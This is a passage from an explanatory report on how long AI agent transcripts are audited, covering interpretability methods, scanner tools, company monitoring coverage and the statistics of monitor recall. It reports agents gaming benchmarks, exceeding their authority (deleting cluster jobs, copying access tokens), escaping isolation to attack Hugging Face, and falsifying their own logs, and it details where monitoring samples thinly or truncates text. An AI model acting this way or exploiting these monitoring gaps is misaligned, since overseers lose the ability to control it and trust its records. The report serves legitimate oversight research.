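This removed 97% to 99% of the links in a small reasoning model's output of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. It removed 90% to 96% in needle tests of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3 1B, and the path from the needle to the answer remained visible. In one example of 1,000 tokens, Rosser and colleagues compared the links at k = 6, where the model found the needle, with those at k = 3, where it didn't. The difference showed that the needle's information reached the answer by two routes, one of them through two blocks in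 the middle of the text.

An auditor should be cautious about using these maps as evidence. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims, and their method leaves out the parts of the model that process each token separately. The search also scores each half of a section by a single block, so it could discard the half containing "30-tonne" if that half begins with something irrelevant. Heavy pruning made the model miss needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, since the same k has to cover more earlier blocks there.

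The two-token test is another weak point. If a verdict begins "The report contradicts itself about the truck", the first two tokens might stay the same even without any link to page 3. Rosser and colleagues found that once two tokens matched, the model usually reproduced the whole output, but an auditor could instead require a match on the words that matter.

### Training a model to use fewer links

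Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself so that there are fewer links to examine. They add a gate to every pair of tokens, which is either open (1) or closed (0), and multiply the ordinary attention weight by it. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the model's average error in predicting text stays below a set limit:

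$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\left[|A_l|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau$$

A_l is the table of gates in layer l, θ stands for the model's parameters, CE is the prediction error and τ is the limit. Training closes more gates while the error is below the limit, and puts more weight on prediction if the error rises above it.

OLMo 7B kept 0.44% of its links, while its prediction error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2, a much smaller model, kept 0.22%. Explaining most of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a sequence of letters took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. Across the tasks tested, such explanations took 5 to 97 times fewer links in the sparse models.

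These models were trained on short texts, of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Draye and colleagues also ran a test at 8,192 tokens, which they call preliminary, and they leave lengths of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open question. Training could also remove links that matter for auditing. If a link matters only when two distant figures conflict, removing it barely changes the average prediction error, so the model can lose it and still stay within the error limit. The sparse model might then be easier to interpret but worse at finding contradictions. It is also a different model from the original, so an explanation of its verdict doesn't necessarily apply to the original model's verdict.

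### What activations add, and who can read them

An invented citation can look exactly like a real one, but the model that wrote it may have processed the unfamiliar name differently, and its activations can reveal that difference. However, Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detected invented details in another model's text nearly as well as in its own model's text, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the knowledge of the model reading the text, which it can apply to text from any source.

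Reading the activations of the model that wrote a text requires the model's weights or its developer's cooperation, and customers of a closed model normally receive only the text. Someone with the weights and the complete transcript can recompute the activations by running the transcript through the model again. If the transcript is truncated, the recomputed activations will differ from the original ones. An auditor without the weights can run the text through an open model with a probe, which requires that model to process the full text once.

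None of these results measures how well a probe detects a contradiction between two distant passages. The long attacks on Gemini each contain one self-contained request, and the needle tests have a single target. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) comes closest, with a probe meant to identify the tokens where two sources of knowledge conflict in a model's reasoning, but that is a different task from comparing page 3 of a report with page 180.

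A probe could still be useful for this, because it wouldn't have to compare the pages itself. If the model's attention connects "20 tonnes" with "30-tonne" as it reads page 180, the mismatch may leave a trace in the activations there, and the probe needs only to recognise that trace. The probe can't detect the contradiction if the model doesn't make the connection. Researchers could test such a probe by planting contradictory passages at different distances from each other, pairing each text with a version that has no contradiction, and measuring whether the probe's score on the second passage rises only when the passages disagree.

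## How long transcripts are read in practice

Evaluators usually work with an agent's transcript rather than its activations, and people read only a small part of it. A language model labels or searches the text, and a person reads the passages it flags. AI companies check their own agents in a similar way, but they check only a sample of the text, so neither a model nor a person reads the rest.

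### Tools for evaluators

Docent, from the research lab Transluce, lets a person explore a collection of transcripts interactively with a model's help. For example, researchers collected 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks and used Docent to discover that one agent had received leaked data, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026).

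Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a library for writing scanners. A scanner checks every transcript in a set for the same thing. It can use ordinary code, such as a search for an error message, or ask a model a fixed question.

Transect, which researchers at the same two organisations released in October 2026, builds on Scout and is meant for very long runs. Pilditch and colleagues divide its work into five stages:

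1. Ingest converts the log into numbered turns, one for each output of the agent.
2. Select picks the task and the attempts to analyse. By default it takes the earliest successful attempt, so an auditor interested in failures has to change the setting.
3. Scan runs two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use and messages from the human operator, without calling a model. Judged scanners have a model label the agent's activity, using categories that the evaluators define in advance.
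4. Store puts the results in tables.
5. Render produces a report with a timeline, in which the reviewer can go from any label to the turns behind it.

The judge can be one model labelling once, one model labelling several times, or several models voting. In the first two cases, a verifier model reviews labels with a stated confidence or agreement below 0.6, plus a small sample of the rest. The verifier sees the original label, so its review isn't independent.

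### Thirteen million tokens in one report

In the example run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to develop a machine learning method and write a paper about it. The main agent, called the orchestrator, launched sub-agents 79 times, and they accounted for 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. Opus 4.7 was also the judge, and labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times. Its input included the full text of the output and up to three outputs on either side.

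The timeline lets a reviewer quickly see how the agent spent its effort. The agent began with a long stretch of sorting out permissions. Only 2 of the 580 outputs are labeled as forming hypotheses. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three-quarters of the new tokens, while coming up with solutions took about 22,000 tokens. A check against public registries couldn't confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. That doesn't prove the agent invented any of the 18, but a reviewer can check those first.

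The activity labels cover only the orchestrator's outputs. Transect's built-in scanner classifies each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. A separate scanner found 922 cases of one agent reading a file that another wrote, but the purpose of 558 remained unclear. If a sub-agent made up a measurement, the timeline might show only that the orchestrator asked for an experiment. The reviewer would have to open that sub-agent's part of the transcript to find the problem.

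The judge gave the same research label all five times for 81.7% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues warn that such agreement doesn't establish validity, because repeated judgements can share an error. If a model reading the bridge report assumed that "the test vehicle" and the load-test truck were different vehicles, it could call the report consistent all five times. A panel of different models may do better, but they may also share errors. Testing validity requires a comparison with something like independent labels from human experts, which Pilditch and colleagues didn't have for this run. They also didn't measure how many problems a reviewer using the report would miss.

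### What scanners found in benchmarks

In a July 2026 study, Mohl and colleagues compared scanners with people. They used Inspect Scout to look for four kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scanner models. People then reviewed 742 of the results, including some transcripts that the scanners hadn't flagged. The table gives recall and false positive rates, adjusted because flagged transcripts were more likely to be reviewed.

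| Flaw in the benchmark | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: false positives | Sonnet 4.6: recall | Sonnet 4.6: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can get at the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Agents can guess the answer | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| The required answer format is unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Tools are broken | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

The scanners found flaws in widely used tests. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but in some tasks the answer was in the plotting code. One agent read the labels of two plotted lines in that code instead of running the program and looking at the graph. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the human programmers' fix in the project's version history and copied it.

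Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. They flagged almost every run of CVE-Bench for access to hidden information, although accessing such information is part of that test. They also reported missing software in CORE-Bench, where installing it is part of the task. A monitor for a company's agents would need information about what each agent is allowed to do.

The recall figures may be too high. The reviewers had the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts, which could have made them more likely to agree with it. Mohl and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have overlooked flaws, particularly in long transcripts, and a flaw that both the scanner and the person missed doesn't lower the scanner's measured recall.

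### Where pipelines still cut text

Transect's built-in activity judge receives at most 300 characters of each message by default (about 50 words), and at most 300 characters of the reasoning. It also gets tool names but not tool results. This may be enough to tell writing from debugging, but it is far too little to check facts. In the 13-million-token example, Pilditch and colleagues used their own scanners, which gave the judge the full text of each output.

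Some pipelines shorten the text but let the model retrieve the rest. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor model transcripts of another model's past behaviour to help it design tests that might provoke bad behaviour. Software shortened the long blocks and added a note naming the tool that would return the full version. The full text stays available, but the auditor will retrieve it only if something suggests that the hidden part matters.

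A third design shortens transcripts according to who wrote the text. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's risky actions before the agent carries them out. The auditing model gets only the most recent records, up to a fixed number. Software shortens ordinary tool output in those records, such as web pages and command logs, but keeps everything the agents wrote in full. The auditing model also always gets the original task description, so it still has the user's original instructions when early records are dropped. But a restriction that the user added halfway through could be lost, and so could a malicious instruction hidden far down a web page.

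To save money, their system uses simple rules to decide which actions the model should audit. On 149 test runs, auditing every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Using the rules lowered these figures to 72.8% and 5.9%, and cut average token use from 47,800 to 14,600 per run. But on a separate validation set, the system flagged 24.2% of the safe runs with the same rules, so the false positive rate is uncertain. The experiment didn't vary the truncation, so it doesn't show how many unsafe runs were missed because text was cut. The runs were also short, with about eight audits each when the model checked every action.

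The model caught ten unsafe runs only when it audited everything. In two of them, the decisive action was a click in a web browser. The log identified the button by a number instead of its text, so the rules could not detect that the click was harmful.

### Monitoring inside AI companies

Companies mostly read their agents' transcripts after the fact, which they call offline monitoring. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises how Anthropic samples its internal traffic. In the table, a completion is what the model wrote in one call, and a prompt is everything it received.

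| Internal traffic | Monitor | What it reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | Completion only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, from common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
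| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The first row has full coverage, but a monitor that reads only completions doesn't have the user's instructions or the tool results, unless the model repeats them.

The 0.2% rate means that one call in 500 is read. If calls are sampled independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one call in a run of 100 is read. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all occurred in this kind of traffic.

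A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers, who read them by hand. Someone from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Some activity was not monitored at all. In one case, sub-agents were running with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, so the coverage in the table may already be out of date.

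OpenAI also monitors its internal traffic. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cite a case OpenAI reported from this monitoring. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. A monitor has to see both the request and the action to recognise that the model exceeded its authority. Lim and Neo note that outside researchers can't use these records, and that for many open-weight models nobody does this kind of monitoring.

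Companies can also search old transcripts. For eleven months, a faulty setting switched off Anthropic's filters for biological weapons in about 133 million exchanges with contractors. It also switched off the logging of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in this period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those 62. Because a model did almost all the reading, that conclusion depends on the share of worrying transcripts the model caught, which can't be determined from the number of flags.

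### The records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

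The team had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average were two million, the set would total 2.6 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 60 years to finish it. OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could in principle read that much text in under seven minutes.

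GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, often by managing large groups of sub-agents. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out a small number of passages for the team to inspect. The team checked what it could, but many messages made little sense without a lot of surrounding text, so it often had to rely on the agents' conclusions.

Some of the analysis agents' conclusions were wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whoever they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and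 suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. It thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available.

The records weren't fully reliable. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the log show a different command from the one it ran. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique. Even a perfect reader could be misled by such a transcript, because its text is false.

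### Two thousand false alarms for nine finds

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which 10 are bad, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The monitor flags 9 of the bad transcripts and about 2,000 of the 99,990 clean ones, so fewer than one in 200 flagged transcripts is bad.

At half an hour per flag, checking all 2,000 would take one person about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. A team that checked 50 a week would need 40 weeks, and by then the company would have many more transcripts to check.

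A second monitor could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 8 bad transcripts and 40 false alarms would remain, which the team could read in a week. But two models may well flag the same clean transcripts, so their agreement can make a result look more certain than it is. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 1,000 would remain.

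The false positive rate matters even more in a very large search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic looked for evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, and found four. At a false positive rate of 2%, a search of that size would produce 9.6 million false alarms, and even a rate of one in a million would produce 481.

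### Why a monitor can't count what it missed

Anthropic disclosed three of those four incidents on 30 July. The fourth happened in January, but nobody discovered it until August. Until then, a list of three incidents would have looked complete.

The company in the example has the same problem, because it knows only that it has confirmed 9 bad transcripts. The number of finds F depends on two unknowns, the number of bad transcripts B and the recall r:

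$$F = B \times r$$

Finding nine bad transcripts could mean that there were 10 and recall was 90%, but also that there were 18 and recall was 50%, or 90 and 10%. Recall can't be worked out from the number of flags either. If recall on the 10 bad transcripts fell to 5%, as it did for one monitor on heavily padded transcripts, the number of flags would drop only from about 2,009 to about 2,000.

To learn more, the company could have people read some of the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. There are about 98,000 of these, and only one is bad, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including it. If people read 3,000 and found nothing, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was bad, but there could still be almost 100 missed cases.

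Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring recall reasonably well takes about 100 confirmed problems. To find that many, people have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has a problem, and about a million if one in 10,000 does.

Planting bad actions takes much less work, but the monitor's recall on planted actions may not match its recall on real ones, as with errors planted in documents. A mismatch is especially likely if the agent is trying to hide its misconduct or does something nobody thought to plant.

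Auditors can sometimes use a second record of the same events to check how complete their transcripts are. METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched its transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. This check can't measure how much the analysis agents overlooked in the transcripts they had.
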